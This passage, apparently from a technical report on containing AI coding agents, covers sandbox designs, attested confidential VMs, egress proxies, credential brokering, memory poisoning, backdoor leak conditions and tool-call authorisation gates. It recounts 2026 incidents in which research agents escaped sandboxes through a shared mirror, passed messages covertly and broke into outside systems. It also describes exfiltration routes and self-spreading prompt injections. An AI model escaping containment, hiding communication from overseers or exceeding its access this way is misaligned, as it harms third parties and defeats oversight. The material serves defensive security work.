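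Some sandboxes also slow the agent's work. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports on nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads roughly 20–40% slower. Maiti does not describe how the company measured this. The network delay was negligible beside the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model took to respond, and the agents rarely had to wait for files. A coding agent that compiles a large project may read far more files, so the firm should time its own builds before choosing a sandbox.

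Sandlock's supervisor delays each message it handles. In a test with 256-byte messages, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, a tiny increase compared with a model's response time.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A supervisor can enforce its rules only while the agent cannot tamper with it. If the agent escapes onto the host where the supervisor runs, it can change the rules and erase the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose memory the host's operating system cannot read or alter.

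Some processors can protect an entire virtual machine in this way, making it a confidential virtual machine. Arm, AMD and Intel each have a version. Whoever controls the host can read everything in an ordinary virtual machine's memory, but cannot read a confidential one's. The host still provides the memory and controls when the machine runs, so it can stop the machine.

Attestation lets someone check what such a machine contains before trusting it with a secret:

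1. As the machine is set up, trusted firmware computes a hash of its initial contents, including the kernel and start-up settings.
2. The person checking sends a fresh random number.
3. The firmware returns a signed statement that contains both the hash and the number.
4. The person verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old statement.

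Like a hash of a model file, attestation identifies the software but does not show that it behaves well. It also does not show whether an attacker has taken over the software since it started.

### Airlock

Abdollahi and colleagues put the agent and its supervisor in two separate confidential virtual machines. They built the system on OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents under a supervisor. If the firm used it, the command from the coding model would pass through these steps:

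1. The engineer gives the supervisor's machine a list of servers that the agent may contact, a list of files that it may read or write, and the real access keys.
2. Each machine gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other by its hash. The firmware checks that the policies agree, creates an area of memory that only these two machines can use, and removes any memory that the agent's machine shares with the host. Neither machine can change its policy afterwards.
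3. The agent starts in a container on its own machine, together with a small program called the broker.
4. When the installation script tries to open a connection, the broker passes the request to the supervisor through the shared memory. The supervisor checks the destination, opens the connection from its own network interface and relays the data. The agent has only placeholder keys, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in requests to approved servers.
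5. When the script tries to open a file, that request goes to the supervisor's machine too, because the agent's entire file system is stored there. A separate check allows or refuses it.
6. The supervisor's machine records file requests and connections in an outside log that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the log has stored its record.

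Under the threat model, the agent may be hostile from the start and may take over everything in its own machine, including the kernel and the broker. The host's operating system may also be malicious and cooperate with the agent. A hijacked broker could forge requests, but the supervisor would still have to approve each one because the agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own.

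The trusted computing base consists of the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine. That includes a complete Linux kernel, which is far larger than the operating system Anderson considered too big to verify in 1972. The design improves security mainly because the narrow connection between the two machines gives the agent much less to attack. If the agent broke into the supervisor's machine, the rules and keys would be compromised, but the outside log would still hold the earlier records, except for some from the last few seconds.

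No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so the researchers measured performance on a small development board that imitated those features in software. They ran 12 agent tasks six times each, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the internet, and compared Airlock with OpenShell in a single confidential virtual machine.

| Average per task | One machine | Airlock | Increase |
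|---|---|---|---|
| Local work, such as commands and file access | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds | 33% |
| Whole task, including model calls | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 7% |

The outside log raised the average time for a whole task to 95.0 seconds. In separate tests, the connection between the two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than a connection within one machine. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but the typical delay was 2.5 times as long when a program saved each small write to disk before continuing.

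The baseline already used a confidential virtual machine, so these figures leave out the overhead of moving to one from an ordinary server. The agent had two processor cores under Airlock and three in the baseline, which may explain some of the slowdown. The researchers expect better results on real hardware. They did not check whether the agents' answers were correct in either set-up.

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude several kinds of harm:

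- The agent may misuse a service that the policy allows. If it may upload to a code-hosting site, it can upload the firm's source code there.
- The host may refuse to run either machine.
- The agent and a malicious host may signal to each other through timing or competition for shared hardware.
- Someone may alter stored files or restore an old version of them, unless the operator adds separate disk protection.
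- Someone with physical access may attack the hardware, which becomes a serious gap if the operator is the adversary.

Versions for Intel and AMD processors remain future work and would need the manufacturers' cooperation.

### Misconfiguration and software flaws

An operator can undo any of these boundaries with one careless setting. If the engineer shares the whole home folder with a container, the installation script can read the SSH key. Frontier models have escaped poorly configured containers in tests, according to Rashidi's survey.

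A correctly configured sandbox can still be compromised through flaws in the kernel, the virtual machine monitor or the sandbox software. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier findings of vulnerabilities in gVisor's network software, and the 2026 incidents at AI laboratories involved software flaws as well as configuration mistakes. The firm therefore has to install security updates for the sandbox as promptly as for any other software exposed to attackers.

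Little direct evidence shows how much safer one isolation design is than another. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and found that researchers almost never test these designs against one another on a shared benchmark. The usual ranking puts microVMs above gVisor and gVisor above containers, based on how much of the host each design exposes. That is a sound reason for the firm to prefer a microVM for a model of unknown origin, but it doesn't show how often each design would fail.

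### Files that trusted programs run later

The firm needs to get the model's work back, so its sandbox will probably share the project folder with the host. Code in the sandbox can then cause harm outside it without escaping. The code can write a file it is allowed to write, which a trusted program on the host later runs with the engineer's full permissions.

Docker's *Workspace trust* lists common files that can do this. Git, the version-control program, runs scripts called hooks when an engineer saves or uploads changes. A code editor may run tasks when someone opens the project, and build tools follow commands in the project's build files. Docker advises engineers to treat these files like an untrusted contribution and review them before committing, building or opening the project. Git's usual list of changes leaves out hooks, so engineers need to check those separately.

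Pillar Security's *The week of sandbox escapes* reports that in several of the escapes in its July 2026 research, agents wrote files they were allowed to write, and the host later trusted those files. A stronger boundary would not have solved the problem, since a microVM with a shared folder passes the same files to the host as a process sandbox does.

A sandbox can block writes to the riskiest files. The command sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, protects Git hooks, shell start-up files, editor settings and the agent's own configuration, even in folders where commands can otherwise write. NVIDIA recommends that an agent never be able to change its own configuration files, even with a user's approval.

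Such lists can easily be incomplete. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a related tool that puts the whole agent in a sandbox. On Linux, that tool lists the files to protect at launch, so the list does not cover a repository that the agent creates or downloads later. The firm also cannot block changes to source code and build files, because the model's job is to change them. The firm should build and test the project inside the sandbox too, and have someone review the changes before any program on the host uses them. Sandlock can help by holding file changes in a separate layer until the operator accepts or discards them.

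The harness is itself a trusted program that reads the project. Rashidi describes a flaw that let older versions of Claude Code run code from an untrusted project before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. At the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest in 2026, entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules required attacks to work through ordinary use, without relying on unsafe modes.

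### Sandboxes in everyday use

A harness may come with a sandbox that is off by default, as is the case for Claude Code's command sandbox, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the user turns it on but it cannot start, perhaps because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless a setting is changed to make Claude Code exit instead. By contrast, Codex sandboxes local commands automatically in its default mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

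A working sandbox may also cover less than the engineer expects. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands. Its file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, while hooks and local tool servers run with the user's full access. By default, sandboxed commands can read most files on the computer, including those that contain credentials. The installation script could therefore read the SSH key, although it couldn't change the start-up file and could send the key out only through an approved route. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends putting the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a broader sandbox.

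Some developer tools do not work in a sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker and the file-watching program Watchman as incompatible with its command sandbox, and several command-line tools written in Go may fail on macOS. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* notes that an overly strict sandbox can cause failures that look like unrelated bugs, such as a message that Docker is not running.

When a sandbox blocks a tool such as Docker, an engineer trying to finish a task may exempt the tool from the sandbox. The exempted command then runs with the engineer's full access. If it follows instructions in a project file, the model can write those instructions before the command runs. A microVM with its own copy of Docker makes the exemption unnecessary.

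Inconvenience may also discourage people from using sandboxes at all. In Prasakis's informal survey, 33 coding-agent users had tried one. Eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked having to set up their tools again, and seven found file sharing slow or difficult. Of those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it.

Graphics processors are harder to isolate because programs reach them through a complex driver in the host's kernel. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents and the local models they used in gVisor sandboxes on a machine with eight NVIDIA processors. They had to install NVIDIA's driver on the host and enable a gVisor component that passes requests to it, so a flaw in the driver could still let an attacker escape the sandbox.

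This is another reason to run the model separately from the commands it issues. Installing packages and testing ordinary software usually do not require a graphics processor, so the sandbox for the commands can run without one.

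## Limiting network access, credentials and stored memory

If a microVM has an open network connection, the attacker's installation script can send out the firm's source code without escaping the microVM. The coding model needs some connection to download packages, so the firm has to control what travels over it. The firm also has to decide which keys to put in the sandbox and what to keep when a task ends.

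### The five conditions for a leak

Matsuoka writes the condition for a leak as S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R, where ∧ means "and". Suppose the firm's model has a backdoor that, after a certain date, sends any access key it finds to an attacker's server. The leak then needs all of the following:

| Condition | In the firm's case | How the firm could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| S: access to a secret | An access key is in the sandbox | Keep the key outside |
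| T: an active trigger | The date has passed | Find the trigger, which is very hard |
| A: authority to act | The harness runs any command the model outputs | Refuse the command |
| E: an open exit | The sandbox can connect to the attacker's server | Block the connection |
| R: a receiver | The attacker can collect and decode the data | Little the firm can do |

Removing any one of the five stops the leak. In practice the firm can work only on S, A and E, because it doesn't know the trigger and doesn't control the attacker's equipment. The attacker may not need a server, since data left on a public file-sharing site is available to anyone who knows where to look.

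This is why an offline model cannot send data home, whatever its weights encode. E is false, so the whole condition is false. This holds only while nobody moves the model's output to a networked machine, since an ordinary-looking answer can contain hidden data. Being offline also prevents only leaks. An offline model with a shell can still destroy the project by deleting its files.

Matsuoka describes an experiment in which all five conditions held. In Back-Reveal, Zhang and Pei (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models to react to combinations of ordinary subject words. When the words appeared, the agent looked up its stored notes about the user, encoded them and sent them to the attacker's server in a retrieval request. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time. Triggers of two or three words went off by accident in fewer than 0.3% of cases, and the models' scores on a general benchmark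 fell by less than 1%, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the change. The user profiles were synthetic. The attack also required an agent that could both read its notes and contact a server of the attacker's choosing, and many operators could prevent that combination.

### Filtering outgoing connections

The safest starting point is a sandbox with no network access, to which the operator adds only what the job needs. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source system that does this for agents in microVMs. If the firm's model ran a command to download a package, the request would go through these steps:

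1. **Default denial.** The microVM has no network card. Its only way out is a channel to a proxy, a program on the host that makes connections on the sandbox's behalf. A script that tries to bypass the proxy reaches nothing.
2. **Allowlist.** The proxy compares the requested server and port with a list from the operator. The package registry is on the list. If a server isn't, the request waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it.
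3. **Name resolution.** The proxy, not the sandbox, looks up the server's numerical address.
4. **Address check.** The proxy refuses addresses on the host's internal network and those of cloud metadata services, which can hand out credentials. It then connects to the exact address it checked, so an attacker can't point the name somewhere else in between.
5. **Server name check.** An encrypted web connection normally opens with a message that names the server in readable form. The proxy refuses the connection if that name is hidden or differs from the one the sandbox asked for.

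A separate program, which the agent cannot reach, approves or refuses each connection and signs a record of it.

Name resolution needs this care because a lookup can itself send data out. If a script asks for the address of "secret-text.attacker.example", the request goes to the name server for attacker.example, where the attacker can read the first part of the name even if the script never opens a connection. Ghosh's proxy therefore doesn't look up an unlisted name until someone has approved it. Ghosh cites OpenAI's report in September 2026 that a research agent had reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which its network filter did not cover.

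An allowlist of servers still permits everything those servers offer. Rules can also restrict a web request's method, such as GET for fetching something or POST for sending something, and its path, which identifies what the request is for. The firm could allow GET requests for packages and refuse requests that publish new ones. However, the proxy can read the method and path of an encrypted request only if it decrypts the connection, which requires the sandbox to trust a certificate that the proxy controls. By default, Ghosh's proxy decrypts connections only to servers for which it holds a key. For other encrypted connections, it can read only the server and port. Even a rule that allows only GET requests can let data out, because a GET request can carry data in its path.

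Ghosh's system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, including one that tried to reach a metadata address. The developers also fed malformed input to its parsers and fixed the nine faults they found. They tested this first version themselves, so the results show only that the rules work as intended on the cases they thought of.

The proxy also filters only the traffic that goes through it. Matsuoka describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let instructions in an email make the assistant retrieve confidential data and encode it in an outgoing request. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no attacks on customers. The firm could have a similar gap if its chat window automatically loads images from addresses in the model's output, because the engineer's browser would then make the request from outside the sandbox. Turning off automatic loading of remote content prevents these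 requests.

### Credential brokering

Some of the firm's approved servers will require a key. If the key is in the sandbox, any script there can copy it. Credential brokering avoids this by having the proxy add the key after the request has left the sandbox. Like Airlock, Ghosh's system gives the sandbox only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key. It also limits where the key can go:

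- The engineer ties the key to particular servers and to one header, a labelled field in a web request. The proxy makes the replacement only there.
- If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt.
- The proxy removes the key from the server's reply, in case the server repeats it.

The system also leaves out common credential files when it copies the project into the sandbox. It does not start if any remaining file contains a key it is supposed to protect.

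A script that steals the placeholder for the key gets nothing of value, but it can still read the source code, which the model needs for its work. The model can also do anything through the proxy that the key permits. If the key allows its holder to create public repositories, the model can publish the source code without learning the key. The firm should therefore issue a key that can only read the one repository and that expires soon after the task.

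Brokering also does not stop a program from using somebody else's key. A tampered package could contain a key to the attacker's own account on an approved code-hosting site, and a script could use it to upload the project there. An allowlist of servers would let the upload through, but a proxy that decrypts the connection could block it by refusing any key other than the firm's.

### Leaks through approved destinations

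Like Airlock, Ghosh's system controls which servers an agent contacts but not what it sends them. Some approved servers also fetch content from other servers on request. Ghosh warns that one of these, the public package proxy for the Go programming language, can relay data from the sandbox to third parties.

Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security start-up AIR found a way for an agent in Vercel Sandbox, a commercial service, to send data to an attacker through an approved server. The agent could present a specially made digital certificate to that server. When the server processed the certificate, it sent a request containing the data to the attacker's server. The sandbox never contacted the attacker directly, so its own record of connections looked normal. AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, and said that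 Vercel needed time to work out a fix.

Matsuoka's remedy is to ensure that no single run of an agent has free access to both secrets and a way to send them out. The firm could download packages in one sandbox that contains no source code, then build and test in another that contains the source code but has no network connection. The packages would then have no direct way to transmit anything they read in the second sandbox.

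The separation fails if something carries data from one sandbox to the other. A model might copy an access key into its notes during an offline session and send it out in a later session with network access. If the harness keeps those notes between sessions, the five conditions need not all hold at the same time.

### Memory and shared caches

Stored notes can carry instructions as well as secrets. Matsuoka describes an attack in two stages. In the first, a piece of text s causes the harness to write a rule r into memory, changing it from m₀ to m₁. In the second, another text t causes the agent to retrieve the rule and act on it:

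m₁ = Write(m₀, r | s)

a = π(x, t, Retrieve(m₁, t))

Here x is the current request, π is the way the agent chooses actions, and a is the action it takes. For example, a package's documentation might lead the firm's model to save a note that release builds must include a particular script. Weeks later, an engineer asks for a release build and the model adds the script. The documentation and the request each look harmless on their own. Downloading clean weights wouldn't remove the rule, because it is stored in the notes.

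Matsuoka reviews experiments suggesting that this kind of attack works well in the laboratory. AgentPoison (Chen and colleagues, 2024) planted examples in the memories or reference collections of three kinds of agent. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, even though the planted material made up less than 0.1% of the store. In a later study of assistants that save facts about their users, one model stored the attacker's false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts. When an assistant later retrieved such a memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of cases. The overall success rate, from storing the memory to retrieving it and acting on it, varied widely with the model and the memory software.

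If agents exchange messages, a planted rule can also spread between them. AgentWorm (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw, a popular agent harness, in an isolated network. One message led an agent to write an instruction into its start-up file, follow it after a restart and pass it to other agents. The full sequence succeeded in 63% of trials. In all 90 tests of persistence, the instruction survived five restarts. Blocking the harmful command did not necessarily stop the spread, so an agent that did no damage itself could still infect one with more permissions.

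In the same experiment, the most specific written warning in the agents' prompts cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Running each agent in a temporary sandbox that couldn't change the start-up file cut it to zero. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that the researchers examined had the sandbox turned on.

Starting a new sandbox for each task, which NVIDIA suggests for other reasons, also removes planted notes if the firm keeps only the code changes that an engineer has reviewed. If the firm wants to keep notes, Matsuoka advises recording where each one came from, preventing outside text from creating rules or permissions, and checking authorisation again when a remembered fact leads to an important action.

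Deleting a sandbox doesn't remove files it has saved to services outside it. Many organisations keep a package cache, a local server that stores downloaded packages so that each sandbox doesn't have to download them again. If sandboxes can write to the cache, one task can leave a file there for the next. Sandboxes should therefore have read-only access to the cache, and a separate trusted program should add packages.

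### Four deployments and the controls that protect them

Matsuoka compares four ways of running a model that may contain a hidden destructive rule:

| Deployment | Main features | Worst remaining outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Local chat model | No tools, keys, network access or lasting memory | Misleading text, or a secret that a person passes on |
| Isolated agent with tools | A sandbox with files it can change, fixed start-up settings, no network or contact with other agents, and a saved copy to restore | Loss of the files in the sandbox until the operator restores them |
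| Networked agents with shared memory | Broad tools, common keys, changeable add-ons and no separate recovery system | Destruction across the whole group, followed by reinfection |
| Hardened networked agents | Signed releases, checks on memory and messages, narrow permissions, and backups and logs the agents can't alter | Failure of individual agents without damage to the whole group |

If the firm ran its model in a disposable sandbox with no network connection during builds, the model would be close to an isolated agent. If the firm later gave ten such agents a shared memory and one powerful key, they would move to the most dangerous row, even with the same weights.

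Matsuoka then works out the smallest sets of controls that would prevent a disaster in a large group of agents. The disaster in question is mass destruction of data, not a leak. It has six conditions: a hidden rule exists, it survives until needed, something triggers it, the agents have authority to act, they can reach valuable targets, and containment and recovery fail. The attack must also reach enough agents by one of three paths:

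- A compromised model or add-on spreads the rule before use, and a widely distributed trigger activates it.
- Poisoned memory or settings spread the rule after release, and a widely distributed trigger activates it.
- Infected agents pass it on to one another.

Every path needs all six conditions, so eliminating any one condition blocks them all. A defender who eliminates none of them has to close the paths with one of two sets of controls. The first set blocks widespread triggers and spread between agents. The second blocks compromised releases, poisoned memory and spread between agents. Both sets are minimal, since leaving out any control reopens at least one path. For instance, scanning every downloaded model doesn't stop someone from poisoning memory later.

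Matsuoka considers the hidden rule and its trigger hard to detect, because the defender would have to know what to look for. The defender can more easily control what the model is authorized to do and how to recover from damage. A check outside the model can block a mass deletion, and backups that agents cannot reach can limit the damage. For the firm, offline backups are a cheap safeguard against destruction, but they don't help once source code has leaked.

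An infection can keep spreading between agents even if each type of agent looks safe alone. In Matsuoka's worked example, which uses invented numbers, an infected networked agent infects an average of 0.75 others of its own type and 0.40 agents of a more isolated type. An infected isolated agent infects an average of 0.45 others of its own type and 0.55 networked agents. Within each type alone, the infection would die out because each agent infects fewer than one other of its own type. With both types together, it can grow because 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 is greater than (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.45) = 0.1375. An operator who tests each type separately could miss this.

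The analysis is entirely theoretical. It assumes each control works completely, and Matsuoka ran no new experiments. The review found no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which a dormant rule spread through a group of agents and led to mass destruction. It also found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model's weights.

### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The most serious recent containment failures did not require a backdoor. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes a research environment much like the one recommended above. Agents ran in separate containers. They could not contact public package registries and instead used an internal mirror running a product called Artifactory. Some tasks had filtered web access.

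In May 2026, an agent needed files for a training task but couldn't download them. It tried and failed to make the mirror fetch them, but discovered that it could write a file there. A few days later, another agent left a note on the mirror asking for a file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the mirror became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared key that let them write to the mirror, so they didn't need to break in. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet.

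An internal team noticed some of the agents' activity in May, but the agents continued. In June, they used another flaw to gain administrator access to the mirror. A security alert followed, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the mirror offline only after heavy traffic crashed it on 4 July. It then removed the common key from new tasks, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the types of request agents could make. Tests of hacking ability resumed on 7 July.

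Within two days, agents had found another flaw in the mirror. One agent had already taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls blocked its attempt to reach the internet directly. It got out through the mirror, which the rules allowed it to use. Blocking known bad paths had left other paths open. Agents also resumed leaving messages, this time in folder names.

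Over the next few days, agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for material that would help them with the tests. They exploited vulnerabilities there and used other people's keys that they had found online. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later. The main model was an internal research prototype, and OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. JFrog (2026), the maker of Artifactory, confirmed that it had worked with OpenAI to fix the flaws, and said the full chain of events used 3 million GPU hours. A small firm's model would have far less computing time to search for a way out, although anyone could reuse a method once it was known.

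OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the changes it had made by August:

- It required stronger sandboxes for code written by models and for software that could be compromised while processing their output.
- It redesigned its networks so that taking over one task or service would not by itself give access to the internet.
- It removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing permissions.
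- It extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its stronger models. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

The chatbot incident came after these changes. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments with several layers of isolation, which its strongest models had tried to break. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

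Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause, since the models already had internet access and needed no sandbox flaw to reach real systems. According to Matsuoka's summary of the company's July disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left it on, so the models took real systems for part of the exercise. In one case, a model published a malicious package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour.

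By September Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real. For such tests, Matsuoka advises blocking outside connections physically, checking the block independently and stopping the run if the agent contacts an unexpected address. The firm can check its own block by trying to reach several forbidden addresses from inside the sandbox before it starts the model.

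### Whether separate sandboxes are enough

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, draws a broader lesson from OpenAI's message board. He notes a finding by OpenAI's researchers that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green combines this with the behaviour of the agents at OpenAI. Although those agents were in separate sandboxes, they left instructions in a shared package cache, which changed what other agents did. Green calls these "the two halves of a worm", meaning text that takes over an agent and an agent that carries the text to the next one.

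Green then considers email, workplace chat and shared documents in place of the package cache. Personal assistants from many companies and households read and write these. Each assistant could be in a well-built sandbox and still receive an instruction, follow it and send it on through a channel it is supposed to use. Green acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a worm that spreads this way in the wild.

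A month earlier, in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) had blamed poor design. Every agent could reach one shared component with network access, which Horatau considers a classic failure of isolation. Browser designers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually break their sandboxes, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. In Horatau's view, OpenAI took models trained to find vulnerabilities and ran them in an environment that wasn't designed to contain hostile code.

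The incidents give Horatau plenty of support. OpenAI gave many tasks the same key, let agents write to the mirror and restarted tests two days after a serious compromise. Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the mirror without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Anthropic's open connection was a configuration mistake. AgentWorm's spread stopped completely when the agents ran in temporary sandboxes.

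In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first treated the intrusion mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* helps relate the two explanations by separating the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. Better training can reduce the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents receive more access.

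Which diagnosis is better depends on what the agent is for. The firm's coding model doesn't need to write anything that other agents read automatically, so the firm can remove the shared channel and follow Horatau's advice. An assistant that answers email can't work without such a channel, so Green's argument is much stronger there. Good configuration is hard even for isolated tasks. When OpenAI set its own models to attack the environment it had rebuilt after the incident, they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly separate tasks.

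## Authorising each tool call outside the model

The firm's sandbox limits what commands can access, and its proxy limits which servers they can reach. Neither checks whether an action fits the task. Suppose an engineer asks the coding model to fix a login bug and push the change to a branch called fix-login. The key and server access needed for that push might also let the model overwrite the main branch or push to another project. The firm therefore also needs to check each tool call before it runs.

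### Separating the proposal from the permission

A basic harness holds the firm's credentials and runs any well-formed call the model outputs, without separately checking whether the call is permitted. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone without authority can get it to misuse the authority it has.

A separate program, the gate, treats every tool call as a request, compares it with the operator's rules, and either runs it or refuses it. The gate is a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, so the model must be unable to bypass or alter it. Because the gate is ordinary code, it makes the same decision on the same request regardless of any justification in the model's output.

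### One push, four checks

How much a gate stops depends on what it examines. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, built four gates of increasing strictness. Their 12 tools handled email, files, web requests, shell commands and industrial settings, but the same checks could apply to the firm's push:

1. **Tool allowlist.** The gate checks only the tool's name. If "push" is on the list, the model can push anything to any address.
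2. **Simple argument checks.** The gate looks for the firm's server, git.firm.example, in the address. This stops a push to attacker.example, but not one to git.firm.example.attacker.example, which belongs to the attacker. It also misses git.firm.example@attacker.example, because network software reads the part before the @ as a user name.
3. **Hardened argument checks.** The gate splits the address into its parts, as the network software will, and requires an exact match with the server's name. Both disguised addresses fail, but the model can still push to the main branch.
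4. **Task-bound permissions.** The gate allows only what this task needs, which is one push to fix-login in one repository. The researchers' version also restricts sending once the agent has read confidential data.

The researchers counted how many of 33 attack variants each gate would admit. All 33 had worked against an unprotected system. Some added a second recipient to an email, used a file path that led outside the permitted folder or chained a second command onto a shell command.

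| Gate | Variants admitted, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | 27 |
| Simple argument checks | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 |
| Task-bound permissions | 1 |

These checks work best on tools with a few well-defined arguments. A shell takes a whole program as its argument, so it is hard to check in advance what a command will do. The firm should keep the shell in the sandbox, without the repository key, and offer "push" as a separate tool that runs outside the sandbox.

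### Frameworks that check the tool but not its arguments

Many agents have little more than a limit on which tools they can call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three limit which tools a model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. Developers can add such a check.

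Mellafe Zuvic simulated an attack on a shop, using a fixed output in place of a compromised model. The output was a tool call to redirect the shop's income to an attacker's account. LangChain executed the call because the account number was in the right format. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own gate, blocked the same call because the account was not on the shop's verified list.

ScopeGate checks that the policy covers the tool, that restricted arguments have approved values, and that any payment is within a limit. Some calls also need a key that prevents accidental repetition. If anything goes wrong during the checks, ScopeGate refuses the call. It stopped all 48 disguised or malformed calls in a prepared set. In a separate test, an attacking model received the reason for each refusal and tried again over 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls the model made.

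An early version of ScopeGate had a bug that let a payment of NaN, the special value computers use for a result that is not a number, pass its limit check. The check tested whether the payment exceeded the limit, which is always false for NaN. The current version requires a finite number within the permitted range.

### How AgentCap issues permissions

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a gate, built on capability tokens, that sits between an agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. For each call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token, and a gateway checks the token before forwarding the call.

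A token is a signed list of 13 fields:

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩

The paper's example policy, for an agent that sends money, shows what they do.

| Fields | Meaning | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| j, ρ | Token's identifier and a reference to its audit record | A new pair for each token |
| u, s | Agent and session that may use the token | The agent making this payment |
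| a, r | Action and resource | Write to the account's transfers |
| i | Purpose stated by the model | Pay a bill or send a payment |
| θ | Agent's trust score when the token was issued | At least 0.8 |
| q, e | Times of issue and expiry | 30 seconds apart |
| b | Number of calls allowed | One |
| P | Permissions the agent must already hold | Checking the balance |
| G | Groups of permissions that the policy may forbid in combination | Financial changes |

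The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold, and it checks them in this order:

1. AgentCap has not suspended the agent for earlier suspicious behaviour.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as the recipient, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the stated purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
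6. The agent already holds every prerequisite permission in this session.
7. The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out.

The gateway then verifies the signature and checks that the token has not expired, been revoked or run out of calls. It also checks that the agent, action and resource match those in the token. A token for one payment therefore cannot be used for a second payment or in another session.

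The trust score t starts at 0.8. A normal outcome raises it to t + 0.01(1 − t), while a refusal or suspicious result multiplies it by 0.7. Three bad outcomes in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses permission to make changes after the second and all permissions after the third.

These settings can also hamper legitimate work. In the payment example, the agent needs a score of 0.8, so a single refusal would block further payments until 79 normal outcomes brought the score back to 0.8. An attacker who can provoke one refused call could therefore stop a legitimate payment.

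### Where an argument came from

A payment can have an allowed purpose and a valid format but still go to the wrong person. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the rent, and a transaction record contains a hidden instruction to pay an attacker's account instead. Both payments use the same tool for the same stated purpose.

AgentCap tells them apart by recording which sources supplied each value, known as the value's provenance. The policy's author marks the user's request and certain application fields as trusted, and free text from documents and tools as untrusted. AgentCap rejects the attacker's account number because it appears only in untrusted text. If the landlord's account number is in the user's request, the payment can proceed even if the number also appears in an untrusted document.

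This rule causes trouble when the right value exists only in an untrusted document. If the user says "pay the attached invoice", the account number is on the invoice, which is also where an attacker would put a false one. The user then has to confirm the number, or the operator has to keep a trusted list of suppliers.

### Passing permissions to other agents

An agent may hand part of its job to another. With AgentCap, the second agent receives a token that can be narrower than the original but never wider. If a, r, b, e and d are the first token's action, resource, number of calls, expiry time and remaining hand-offs, the new token must satisfy:

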